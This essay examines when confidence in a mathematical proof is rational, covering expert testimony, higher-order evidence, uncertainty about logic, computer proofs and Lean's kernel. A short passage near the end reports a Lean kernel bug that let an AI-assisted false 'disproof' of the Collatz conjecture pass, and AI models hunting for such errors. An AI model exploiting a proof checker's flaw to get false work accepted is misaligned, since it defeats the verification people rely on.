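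Agreement among experts does not show that they are reliable. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* cites work by Benedikt Löwe showing that measures of agreement between referees cannot reveal whether they judge correctness well. Two referees who miss the same errors will agree as readily as two who are right.

Another endorsement should raise confidence in a claim only if, given the endorsements already received, it would have been less likely had the claim been false. An expert who would repeat whatever the referee said therefore adds no evidence beyond the referee's endorsement. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) proves a similar result for arguments. In its model, a further line of reasoning makes a claim more probable when mathematicians in the far future would be more likely to accept that reasoning if they also accepted the claim.

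Sources can also be independent in one respect but not in another. In November 2026, several independently written programs accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A programming error in one would probably not recur in the others, so each acceptance added some evidence that the proof was correct. But all the programs checked the proof against the same formal statement, so their agreement could not have exposed a mistake in that statement.

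### Ms. Math

So far the expert has judged the agent's own proof. An authority may instead argue for the opposite conclusion, as in the first of the LessWrong post's *two puzzles on rationality of defeat*. An agent has good reason to believe three premises, P1, P2 and P3, and validly derives a theorem, T, from them. Then Ms. Math, a well-known authority on the subject, says that T is false and derives "not T" from the same premises and a fourth, F. Her reasoning is also valid, but F is false, and neither of them knows it. The puzzle is whether the agent should now give up T, and if so, whether that is only because Ms. Math spoke second.

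The agent can't accept everything in the two arguments. At least one of these must be true:

- The agent's derivation contains a mistake.
- Ms. Math's derivation contains a mistake.
- The four premises cannot all be true together.

Only the first is a reason to doubt that P1, P2 and P3 entail T. One participant gave an example of the third, in which the agent proves T in ZFC and Ms. Math refutes it after adding the axiom of determinacy, which says that one player can always force a win in a certain kind of infinite game. That axiom contradicts the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC, so both derivations could be correct.

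The agent can know that the premises conflict without knowing which one to reject. Another participant gave the example of three equations: x = 5, x + y = 4 and 2x + y = 6. Any two of them can be true together, but not all three. To decide which premise to reject, the agent has to consider how credible each part of the two arguments was beforehand.

Suppose the agent had a credence of 0.95 in their own derivation, 0.99 in Ms. Math's, and 0.99 in each of P1, P2 and P3. Suppose too that the possible faults are independent and that each, if present, was equally likely to produce this conflict. The agent then rules out the case in which nothing is wrong and scales up the probabilities of the other cases so that they sum to 1.

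| Possible fault | If F had a credence of 0.9 | If F had a credence of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's derivation | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Ms. Math's derivation | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| One of P1, P2 and P3 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| F | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 1 because there may be more than one fault. If F is a somewhat doubtful assumption, the fault is most likely in F, and the agent can remain fairly confident in their derivation. If F is a well-established result, the fault is most likely in the agent's own derivation. Ms. Math's authority affects both columns because it is a reason to trust her derivation and may also be a reason to believe F.

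A participant in the discussion treated the puzzle differently, as a single update on Ms. Math's verdict. With a credence of 0.99 in each premise, the agent should have a credence of about 0.97 in T, "if it follows". Ms. Math recognises a false claim 90% of the time, and wrongly objects to a true one only 0.01% of the time. After she objects, the credence in T is

0.97 × 0.0001 / (0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.9) = 0.0036

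The participant gave the answer as 0.005, but it is closer to 0.004.

The larger problem is that the calculation treats the entailment as certain. If T certainly follows from P1, P2 and P3, it can be false only if one of them is false. The agent must therefore become more than 99% sure that one of those premises is false, even though Ms. Math accepts all three and uses them in her own argument.

We can correct this by giving the agent's derivation a 5% chance of being flawed. If we count the entailment as one more premise, the agent's credence in T before Ms. Math speaks must be at least 0.92, not 0.97. Suppose, as the participant did, that T is false whenever a premise is false. Suppose also that T is false half the time when the premises are true but the derivation is flawed. After the objection, the agent's credence in T is about 0.002, even lower than before. But the agent now has a credence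 of only 0.55 that a premise is false, and 0.45 that the premises are true and the derivation is flawed.

Both versions depend heavily on how often Ms. Math objects to a true claim. If she did so 1% of the time, the participant's calculation would give T a probability of 0.26, and at 10% the probability would be 0.78. It would be hard to establish that any human expert makes this mistake only 1 time in 10,000. Six of the 20 mathematicians in the studies above rejected a valid proof, although rejecting a proof is a weaker claim than calling a theorem false.

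Several participants replied that, by Bayes' theorem, it makes no difference who spoke second. This is true in the earlier example. An agent who starts at 0.5 and first hears the expert reject the proof drops to about 0.01. If they then check the proof themselves and find no mistake, they rise to 0.09, the same figure as before. In practice the order can matter, because people may read a proof differently once they know what an authority thinks of it. Six of eight mathematicians whom Weber interviewed said that a proof's author would influence how they read it, and one said they would assume the steps in a trusted colleague's proof were correct. If such a reader reports finding no mistake, the report partly reflects their trust in the author.

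### Whether a good argument makes authority irrelevant

Some participants thought the agent should ignore Ms. Math's reputation and consider only her argument. They were drawing on a December 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. He claims that once you know an argument fully, you can learn very little more from the reputation of the person who made it. The site's users revisited the essay in *seq rerun argument screens off authority*.

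One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant. If a sprinkler runs only at night, learning that it is night makes it more likely that the path is slippery. But if you already know that the sprinkler is running, learning that it is night changes nothing. In the same way, an expert's belief is evidence that there are good arguments for a claim, and you no longer need that evidence when you have the arguments themselves:

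P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

An agent who checks proofs infallibly will, after reading a proof, be certain that it is valid or certain that it isn't. An expert's verdict then can't change the agent's credence, which is already 1 or 0.

It fails for anyone who might make a mistake in following the proof. The agent in the earlier example had read the whole proof and reached 0.9, but the expert's verdict still moved their confidence to 0.99 or 0.09. Their reading had shown only that the proof *seemed* valid to them. The expert's verdict adds a second impression of the same proof, and the agent's own impression does not make it irrelevant. In Yudkowsky's comparison, this agent has heard something that sounds like a sprinkler but has not seen the sprinkler running.

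An authority's word matters less as the agent's own checking improves, but only a very good checker could ignore an expert with the invented rates. Someone who was 99% sure of a proof would drop to 52% if the expert rejected it. To stay at 90% or above, they would need to start at about 99.9%.

Yudkowsky gives authority a little weight even after the argument is known. An expert may know of contrary evidence, such as a counterexample to one of the lemmas, and judging a step can take decades of experience. A little weight may be right for an argument of a few lines. But a reader who understands every step of a 1,000-step proof may still have made a mistake somewhere, so the expert's verdict can matter more than the reader's own.

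In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's name influences mathematicians even after they have read the argument. In the first of three experiments, 190 research mathematicians rated how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0 to 100%. For each argument, the researchers told only a randomly chosen group its source. Readers rated an informal argument about the digits of π roughly 8 points higher when they knew it was by Timothy Gowers, a prominent mathematician. Naming J. E. Littlewood as the source of an argument based on a picture added 17 points. But knowing the source made no significant difference to ratings of a formal proof from a textbook. In a second experiment, naming George Pólya made no difference to ratings of a harder proof either.

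Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that authority affects only the uncertainty that remains after someone has read an argument. Bayes' theorem also implies this, since a verdict can't change a credence that is already 1. The experiments do not show that authority is irrelevant to formal proofs in general, because the proofs they used were short enough for a volunteer to read online. The researchers suggest that the author's name might matter for an extremely complex proof, such as Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

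Yudkowsky's claim is more useful when an expert gives a specific reason. Suppose the expert who rejects the proof also points to the step where it supposedly goes wrong. The agent, whose credence is now 0.09, only has to recheck that step. If they take a fresh look and can judge a single step correctly 95% of the time, seeing the flaw lowers their credence to about 0.005. If the step still seems sound, their credence rises to about 0.66, assuming that the proof has no other flaw. The expert's authority still counts, since without the objection the agent's credence would be 0.9 or higher.

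## Whether someone who reasoned correctly should give way to an authority

An agent can check proofs infallibly without knowing that it is infallible. Even this agent may have good reason to doubt a correct proof when a trustworthy expert gives an opinion against it.

Christensen describes such a case in the paper where he refused to bet his house, and *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* quotes it in full. In it, he has coffee with his friend Jocko and then proves a theorem of logic, T. He checks the proof several times, his palms sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then comes in and tells him that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people who take it, and the other 1% are immune. The victims notice nothing wrong with their thinking, though most get sweaty palms.

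The colleague has given Christensen higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well he has reasoned and not about T itself. It is no reason to think T false, as a counterexample would be. It only takes away the support that his proof gave him. Suppose he had a credence of 0.5 in T before he found the proof. Suppose also that drugged people come up with convincing "proofs" of true and false claims equally often, and that immune people find convincing proofs at about the same overall rate. His credence should then fall to

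0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

Suppose that he was immune and the proof was perfect. He has lost nearly all his confidence in T, a theorem he had correctly proved, and he had a good reason to. If T is "not A, or B", he is now unsure whether A entails B, even though it does.

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, asks whether a better reasoner should respond differently. In Skipper's example, Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes an impeccable proof of T, then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning as she wrote it. If she stays certain of T, she in effect assumes, without independent reason, that the drug did not affect her. Skipper argues that this would be dogmatic even if Dr. Smart never makes a mistake in deduction. The reliability of someone's reasoning is an empirical question, like the quality of their eyesight,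 and a person can reason perfectly without knowing the answer. Skipper concludes that even an ideally rational person could be unsure of a logical truth, so ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience.

The argument assumes that evidence about one's own reasoning can affect what one ought to believe about T. Some philosophers deny this, and others accept it but try to keep logical omniscience as an ideal.

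### Christensen's dilemma

Christensen thinks that Dr. Smart is in trouble whatever she does, because three ideals of rationality conflict:

- Her credences should be coherent, so she should be certain of T.
- Her beliefs about matters of fact should fit her evidence, so she should think that the drug probably impaired her.
- Her confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable she thinks her reasoning was.

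She can satisfy any two of these, but not all three. Christensen compares this with Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will, because the mere possibility that he has made a mistake about a theorem means he already falls short of some ideal. Either he is certain of the theorem and ignores that possibility, or he is uncertain and violates logic. He still regards all three as ideals, because people often have to balance one value against another without giving up either.

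Skipper objects that nobody can be under a requirement that is logically impossible to meet. Fred, a baseball fan who believes his team will win because he wants it to, may be psychologically unable to stop believing it, but we can still call him irrational. He would meet the requirement if his mind worked better, whereas Dr. Smart would violate one of the ideals even though her mind could not work any better. Christensen can answer that Dr. Smart is able to meet each ideal separately, but he must then deny that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Some philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas already deny this, so the objection is not decisive.

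A more serious problem is that the three ideals don't determine which one Dr. Smart should sacrifice, although it seems clear that she should give up her certainty about T. Christensen could rank the ideals to give this result, but it would then be hard to explain how she still falls short of ideal rationality, since she has done what she should. Skipper thinks the resulting view would differ little from denying that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. Dr. Smart has a reason to redo the proof when the drug wears off, and a defender might take this to suggest that something is still missing. But anyone who wants accurate beliefs has that reason, whether or not certainty about logic is an ideal.

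### Justification that one cannot use

Smithies considers an argument that someone in Christensen's position might use to dismiss the colleague's warning:

1. It is certain that T is true.
2. If so, it is certain that I have not been led by bad reasoning into a *false* belief in T.
3. Therefore, it is certain that this has not happened.

Smithies agrees that it would be dogmatic for Christensen to argue like this. But in his view the justification for T comes from the logical fact itself, so the colleague's warning can't weaken it and only prevents Christensen from using it. Christensen would go through the same argument just as confidently if his proof were wrong, so his confidence isn't sensitive enough to the truth. Smithies compares this with looking at a hen that has 48 speckles. Your visual experience may represent all 48, but if you would also have guessed 48 for a hen with 47 or 49,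 you aren't justified in believing that it has 48.

Ordinary people should therefore become less confident of T, but an ideally rational Dr. Smart should not, because she would never give the argument for a false claim. Smithies allows that a drug could damage her reasoning, but she would then no longer be ideally rational. An ideally rational Dr. Smart may even accept that her proof is probably flawed, as long as she remains certain of its conclusion.

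One of Skipper's two objections is that people can normally use the justification they have, at least in principle. Fred, for example, has good evidence that his team will win, and he could base his belief on that evidence instead of on his hopes. But according to Smithies, an ordinary logician who hears about the drug has the strongest possible justification for T, and his own evidence stops him from using it. Smithies accepts this consequence and holds that evidence can justify a belief that a person is unable to form properly.

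The other objection is that if Dr. Smart is certain of T but thinks her proof is probably flawed, she must think she probably reached the truth by luck. Skipper imagines this happening many times. Suppose Dr. Smart proves 20 theorems under the drug's supposed influence, and that an impaired reasoner's conclusions are true half the time. If she was impaired, the chance that all 20 would be true is about one in a million. But she is certain that they are all true. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that she is immune should therefore rise from 0.01 to 0.9999, even though she is relying on the same reasoning that is in doubt.

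Christensen raised a version of this problem, and Smithies replies that an ideal agent can be certain that her beliefs are correct without being certain that she reached them by good reasoning, since a demon might have corrupted her reasoning and left the results unchanged. That possibility explains why she can't be completely certain that her reasoning was good, but she can still become almost certain of it.

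### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Michael Titelbaum denies that the conflict can arise. In his view, if Dr. Smart ought to believe T, no evidence could make it rational for her to believe that she ought not to. Philosophers call truths about rationality "fixed points" on this view, because it is rational to believe them whatever evidence a person has. Everyone has justification for these truths from reflection, and no experience can defeat it. Skipper counts Titelbaum among those who think that higher-order evidence never changes what one should believe. On that view, Dr. Smart should trust her correct proof and ignore the news about the drug.

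Claire Field (not the Field who proposed the rule about obvious entailments) offers a counterexample in *Anti-Exceptionalism about Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*. Suppose rationality forbids believing contradictions. A student takes a first course in logic with an enthusiastic instructor who thinks some contradictions are true and that rationality sometimes requires believing them. The instructor presents the best arguments for this view and only weak objections, and by the end of the course the student agrees. The student has an expert's testimony and arguments that no beginner could refute, so this evidence seems to support a false belief about rationality.

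Titelbaum could reply that the student also has justification for the truth. Claire Field answers that this is not enough, because the justification must also be impossible to defeat and determine what the student should believe overall. A beginner may start out with good reason to reject contradictions but have nothing to back it up when faced with opposing arguments. Experience may still undermine a justification that does not depend on it.

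Smithies's explanation doesn't fit this student either. The student isn't drugged and has followed the arguments well. A worse student might have failed to understand them and so kept the true belief. If every false belief about rationality showed impaired reasoning, even experienced philosophers who defended the wrong theory would count as impaired.

Another possible reply is that the student relies on the law against contradictions whenever they weigh evidence, and so always has evidence for it. Claire Field compares this with expecting a dropped mug to fall. Someone who has only watched mugs fall does not have evidence for the complicated laws of physics that explain why they fall.

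The example counts strongly against the claim that evidence can never mislead people about rationality, but it does not settle what the student should do. Claire Field suggests that the student may still be breaking a requirement of rationality, though with an excuse. The philosopher Darren Bradley would say that the evidence changes the requirement, so that the student is required to believe a contradiction. On a similar view, the warning would remove the requirement for Dr. Smart to be certain of T, which is close to Skipper's conclusion.

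### Doubting what the evidence supports

In *Evidence*, Dorst looks for a position between ignoring higher-order evidence and letting it destroy all confidence. You and a colleague, Disa, look at two spoons, and you are rightly confident that the top one is longer. Disa has the same evidence but is not confident. If you were certain that the evidence supported your view, you would conclude that Disa had misjudged it, and you would learn nothing about the spoons from her doubt. So if you should take her doubt seriously, you must be unsure what your evidence supports. Your opinion about the spoons must also depend on your opinion about what the evidence supports. Otherwise, you could accept that Disa had read the evidence correctly and still not change your mind.

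The obvious rule is to adopt whatever credence you learn your evidence supports. Dorst proves that anyone who follows this rule must be certain that their evidence leaves no doubt about what it supports, which rules out the doubt that made Disa worth listening to. Dorst proposes a weaker rule, Trust, and argues that it is exactly what a person needs to always prefer using free evidence to ignoring it.

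This shows that self-doubt and respect for evidence can be combined, but Dorst's model doesn't yet cover Dr. Smart. It represents rational opinions by coherent credences, so a person in the model can be unsure how strongly the evidence supports a claim about spoons, but not whether it supports T. Including that doubt would require treating T as an atomic sentence, as Garber did with entailment claims.

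### A reason to ignore all contrary evidence

The second puzzle in *Two puzzles on rationality of defeat* seems to show that anyone who knows a theorem may ignore authorities who deny it. An agent validly derives T from known premises, and so knows that T is true. Evidence for something false is misleading, so if T is true, any evidence against T is misleading. The agent concludes, before meeting any such evidence, that all of it would be misleading. When Ms. Math says that T is false, the agent dismisses her and goes on believing T.

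This is a form of what is now called the dogmatism paradox, which Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. Each step looks valid, but the same reasoning would let anyone who knows something ignore all evidence against it.

Harman's solution is that new evidence can take away knowledge. The agent's right to conclude that any evidence against T would be misleading depended on their right to be confident of T. Ms. Math's objection weakens that confidence and everything the agent inferred from T, so the agent no longer has the premise needed to dismiss her.

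One reply to *Two puzzles on rationality of defeat* points out that the agent should use conditional probabilities. That participant's figures for the first puzzle show why. The agent has a credence of 0.97 in T, and Ms. Math objects to 90% of false claims and 0.01% of true ones. Before Ms. Math speaks, the agent considers the claim "if Ms. Math objects, T is true anyway".

| How the agent reads the claim | Probability before she speaks |
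|---|---|
| "She won't object, or T is true" | 0.973 |
| T is true, given that she objects | 0.004 |

The agent can be confident of the claim in the first row, but mainly because Ms. Math probably won't object. If she does, only the second figure matters. The lottery ticket and rain examples caused the same confusion.

Kripke also considered someone who decides in advance not to look at contrary evidence. If the agent refuses to listen to Ms. Math and goes on believing T, they will be wrong 3% of the time. If they give up T whenever she objects, they will be wrong about 0.3% of the time, nearly always because T is false and she has failed to notice. The agent should therefore plan to listen, even though they are confident that T is true.

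Another participant warned that changing one's credence by only 30% of the usual amount, because an objection has a 70% chance of being misleading, is a subtler way of ignoring evidence. That 70% is just the probability that T is true *after* taking the objection into account, so using it to shrink the change would count the agent's earlier confidence twice.

None of this helps someone whose credence in T is exactly 1, since no evidence can lower it. This agent should conclude that every objection is misleading. Coherence requires such certainty about every logical truth, though several participants thought that nobody should ever be so certain. Smithies's ideal agent uses this certainty to dismiss the possibility that it has been misled about T.

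### Two experts who disagree about logic

In the cases so far, everyone agrees on what counts as a valid proof. In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams considers two authorities, Ada and Beth, who do not. They disagree about the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is not true".

Ada concludes that we must give up classical logic. She has a credence of 0 in the claim that the sentence is either true or not true, because she thinks this claim entails a contradiction. Beth keeps classical logic and has a credence of 1 in the claim. She instead rejects the assumption that the sentence is true exactly when things are as it says they are. You find both experts persuasive and settle on a credence of 0.5 in the claim.

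The two authorities disagree about whether the right credence is 0 or 1, but they agree that rationality requires one or the other, so both tell you that your intermediate credence is irrational. If you are sure that one of them is right, you must agree that it is irrational, even though you have no good reason to side with either.

Williams compares this with a dispute about where someone called Valentin is. Ada thinks he is in the kitchen, and Beth thinks he is in the garden. They agree that the most accurate credence in "Valentin is in the kitchen" is either 0 or 1, but nobody would call you irrational for a credence of 0.5. Williams argues that we should treat the dispute about logic the same way. The correct logic determines which credence would be accurate, while rationality is about what to do when you don't know. One of the experts may well be right about logic, but both are wrong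 about what you should believe in your position.

The squared-error score supports this. A credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whichever expert is right, whereas siding with one of them at random gives an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. On Titelbaum's view, one of the extreme credences would still be the only rational one, but his view would not help you find out which.

A person who is unsure about logic still faces limits on what they can rationally believe. Williams gives the example of Sally, who has read some apparent counterexamples to modus ponens and is only 80% confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and has a credence of 0.5 in C. She then becomes certain that if A is true, so is C. It would be irrational for her to leave her credence in C at 0.5. It should now be at least 0.8, because C must be true if modus ponens is valid.

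Rules that apply only when a person recognises an entailment cannot explain this, because Sally does not recognise that modus ponens is valid. Williams's doxastic probabilism can explain it, because it covers all the possibilities she takes seriously, including those in which modus ponens is valid. Garber's treatment of an entailment as one more premise also gives 0.8 (1 + 1 + 0.8 − 2).

Two authorities might seem to create the same problem by disagreeing about doxastic probabilism itself. For example, Chara says that someone with no evidence about where Valentin is should have a credence of 0.5 that he is in the kitchen. Diana uses a rival theory in which such a person has a credence of 0 both that he is there and that he is not. Williams replies that the two may be describing the same attitude, complete uncertainty, with different numbers. If so, the person does not have to choose between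 two attitudes. Williams has found no convincing version of the problem, but does not claim to have shown that none exists.

### How to be unsure which logic is correct

In *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, Jehle and Weatherson (2012) work out what credences such a person should have when the choice is between classical and intuitionistic logic. Intuitionists do not accept "p or not p" as a general law, so they reject some proofs that most mathematicians accept, such as this proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let r be √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, it is an example. If it isn't, then r raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. The proof assumes that r is either rational or not, without establishing which.

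Suppose an agent has credence x that classical logic is correct and 1 − x that intuitionistic logic is. Let P₁ be their credences on the supposition that classical logic is correct, and P₂ their credences on the other supposition. Jehle and Weatherson propose combining them as one would for two scientific theories:

credence in p = x × P₁(p) + (1 − x) × P₂(p)

For example, someone who is 95% sure that classical logic is correct must have a credence of 1 in "r is rational or it isn't", supposing that it is correct. If their credence is 0.4 supposing that it isn't, their overall credence is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.97.

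Jehle and Weatherson prove that the combined credences obey the intuitionistic version of the probability axioms, however small the agent's doubt about classical logic. Every intuitionistic entailment is also a classical one, so both sets of credences obey those entailments, and so does any mixture of them. The mixture may violate entailments that hold only in classical logic, but someone who is 95% sure of classical logic cannot have a credence below 0.95 in any classical logical truth.

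Someone who is 95% confident that classical logic is correct may remain unsure of an entailment even after an expert has checked the proof. If the expert establishes beyond doubt that the proof follows the rules of classical logic, this person should be at least 95% confident that the conclusion follows from the premises. Checking the proof again cannot remove the remaining doubt, which is about whether the rules themselves are correct.

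The choice of logic also affects what one can learn about an expert from the expert's own verdicts. Consider the claim "the expert won't approve the proof, or the proof is valid". In classical probability theory, hearing that the expert has approved the proof can never raise one's credence in this claim, because it rules out one of the ways the claim could have been true. Jehle and Weatherson show that if one has even a slight doubt about classical logic, hearing of the approval can raise that credence. They use the result to defend the view that people can learn from their eyesight without first having reason to trust it, but the same mathematics applies to an expert.

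Suppose an agent thinks that, if classical logic is correct, there is a 0.5 probability that the expert approves the proof and a 0.01 probability that the proof is invalid and the expert approves it. The agent's credence in the claim that the proof is valid if the expert approves it is then 0.99 before the expert approves and 0.98 after. Now suppose the agent has a credence of only 0.9 in classical logic. If intuitionistic logic is correct, they think there is a 0.1 probability that the proof is valid and the expert approves it, and they treat everything else as unsettled, so that the claim does not yet count as true. Their credence in the claim then rises from 0.90 to 0.98 when the expert approves, so the approval now seems to be evidence that the expert is reliable. But in both cases the agent ends up with a credence of 0.98 that the proof is valid.

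## Relying on proofs by other people and by computers

On Locke's account, if someone believes a theorem about triangles because a mathematician affirms it, they have probability, not knowledge. By that standard, mathematicians know surprisingly little mathematics, because they regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Computer proofs make the problem harder because some are too long for anyone to read.

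### Theorems accepted on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this kind of standard is too strict. Suppose B has good reasons to believe a claim, and A has good reasons to believe that B has them, but A couldn't understand B's reasons even with help. A's reasons concern B's training and record, and would have no place in a proof. They may still be the best reasons A can get, in which case A would do worse by insisting on working the question out alone.

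In 1991 Hardwig discussed the proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. It concerns functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside the circle of radius 1, and says that the size of aₙ is at most n. Louis de Branges proved it in 1984. The argument needed an inequality, which a colleague, Walter Gautschi, tested by computer. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, who recognised it as a consequence of a result that Askey and George Gasper had published in 1976. De Branges had announced earlier results that turned out to be invalid, so, as ThatsMaths' *De Branges’s Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) recounts, mathematicians did not immediately believe this one. A team at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, went through the proof and confirmed it. De Branges relied on Askey and Gasper for the inequality, and many other mathematicians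 relied on the Leningrad team for the whole proof.

Hardwig held that a belief based on other people's proofs is only as reliable as those people, who must be truthful, competent, careful and aware of their own limits. Either a person can know a theorem without having the evidence for it, or only the community that shares the evidence knows it.

One reply is that trust in mathematics is only a convenience. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) points out that mathematicians can in principle check every step of every proof they use, whereas repeating an experiment may take substantial resources. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a competent reader can become convinced by considering it, without trusting the author. But a proof too long to survey isn't transferable. Neither is a "folk theorem" that specialists accept without a published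 proof, unless any competent mathematician could reconstruct a proof.

Line Edslev Andersen, Hanne Andersen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen have since examined when mathematicians rely on testimony. Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they build on its result. Andersen and colleagues defend this practice because experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways, and so tend to miss different errors. Suppose each expert has the invented rates used earlier, approving 99% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. If someone gave de Branges's proof a credence of 0.1 because of his record, one approval would raise that credence to 0.52, and a second, independent approval would raise it to 0.92.

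### Learning a necessary truth from a machine

In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke considered a computer that reports that some large number is prime. Nobody has proved this or done the calculation by hand. People who believe the report rely on what they know about physics and how the machine works, so their evidence comes from experience. Yet the number is necessarily prime, and someone who did the calculation could know that it is prime without such evidence.

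Entailment claims are also necessary if true, so the student of 1990 could have learned a necessary truth from experience if a reliable machine had reported that the axioms entail Fermat's last theorem. Facts about hardware would then have been relevant to the student's confidence. In 1994, while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, Thomas Nicely traced a discrepancy in his results to a fault in Intel's Pentium chip.

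The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had changed mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be a smallest map needing five colours. So no map needs five colours. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check it by hand.

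Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians are convinced by proofs because they can survey them, but that in the proof of the four-color theorem an experiment with a machine had filled a gap. He compared this with an imagined Martian community whose greatest mathematician, Simon, begins to produce proofs too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought we have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that our grounds come from engineering and physics.

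Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't what makes it a proof. On this view, computers changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematicians had always relied on evidence from experience, since anyone who does a long multiplication in the middle of a proof assumes they did it reliably.

The later history of the theorem supports these replies. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas examined the proof in the 1990s, they found that even the part meant for human readers was so tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. They wrote a new proof that used computers more effectively. Tymoczko was right that confidence in the theorem depends partly on evidence about machines, but Hume had already made a similar point about proofs that people check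 by hand.

### Whether the warrant has to come from experience

Tyler Burge rejected Kripke and Tymoczko's assumption that someone who learns a theorem from a computer must have evidence from experience. In papers from 1993 and 1998, he argued that a person is entitled to accept a message they understand that presents something as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to deliver truths. This entitlement doesn't depend on a record of how often such messages have been true.

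The hearer has to hear or read the message, but Burge argued that perception gives access to what someone has said without being part of the reason to believe it. He compared this with memory in a long proof. A reader on the last page uses memory to keep hold of the earlier results, but facts about memory are not among the premises. If the speaker proved the theorem, the hearer can then know it on a warrant that doesn't rest on experience. Burge extended this to computers, whose messages ultimately derive from the people who built and programmed them.

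Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 that hearing differs from memory, because memory preserves a belief the reader already had reason to hold, while a hearer acquires a new belief and needs perception to know what the speaker said. This seems right to me about computer output. Someone who sees the word "prime" on a screen has learned from experience that the machine gave that answer.

Burge could reply that evidence from experience can defeat a warrant without being part of it. For example, the news about the drug undermined Christensen's confidence in his own proof, even though he had not relied on anyone else for it. But Burge's entitlement holds only until there is reason for doubt, and there usually is reason to doubt a long proof, since long proofs often contain mistakes. Whichever view is correct, the reader still needs to know how often a source of this kind is wrong.

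### How a proof assistant checks a step

A proof assistant makes that question easier to answer by reducing the amount of software the reader has to rely on. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

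Lean treats each claim as a type, meaning a kind of object, and each proof of the claim as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Modus ponens then consists of applying the function:

f : A → B

a : A

f a : B

Before accepting the last line, Lean checks that a has the type A, and it rejects the step if a proves only something similar. A small program called the kernel makes all these checks. *Trust*, part of a guide to checking Lean proofs, explains that the programs that find proofs don't need to be trusted, however complicated they are, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The kernel checks an AI model's proofs in the same way, whether the model guesses wildly or reasons well.

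Pelc (2014) argued in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* that, given what was known, formal derivations were too long to add to anyone's confidence in a theorem, even in principle. The proof assistant Lean makes such derivations manageable by letting a proof use earlier definitions and theorems without unpacking them. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. The argument may still apply to derivations that nobody has written out, but mathematicians now have complete formal proofs of some very hard theorems.

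Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean has checked it still relies on four things.

| What the reader relies on | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A programming error lets an invalid step through | Kernels that other people wrote in other languages, and kernels whose correctness someone has proved |
| The logic and axioms | They contradict each other, or the author has added an axiom | A list of the axioms used, and a proof that Lean's logic is sound if set theory is |
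| The formal statement | It differs from the intended theorem | Experts who read it, and a program that compares it with a separately written version |
| Computers and files | Hardware fails, or the files contain malicious code | Runs on many machines, and checks on an exported file that contains only the proof |

### Errors in the kernel

Kernel errors do occur. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted because of an error in its kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a correction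 ready an hour after the report.

An independent kernel might have rejected the disproof. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels exposes errors that neither would catch alone. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that kernel errors were rare for years, but people found several in 2026 as AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner had not seen an AI system exploit such an error unless someone had asked it to. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs.

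Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker for Lean that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof guards against errors in the design of Lean's logic as well as programming errors. But the proof itself has to be checked, and it assumes that set theory is sound, so a verified checker reduces what a reader has to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it.

The choice of axioms also affects which entailment a Lean proof establishes. Hales cites Benjamin Werner's result that one can translate a version of this kind of logic into ZFC with extra axioms about very large sets. A Lean proof may therefore leave open whether ZFC alone entails the theorem, as Wiles's proof did before McLarty's work.

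### Whether the statement is the right one

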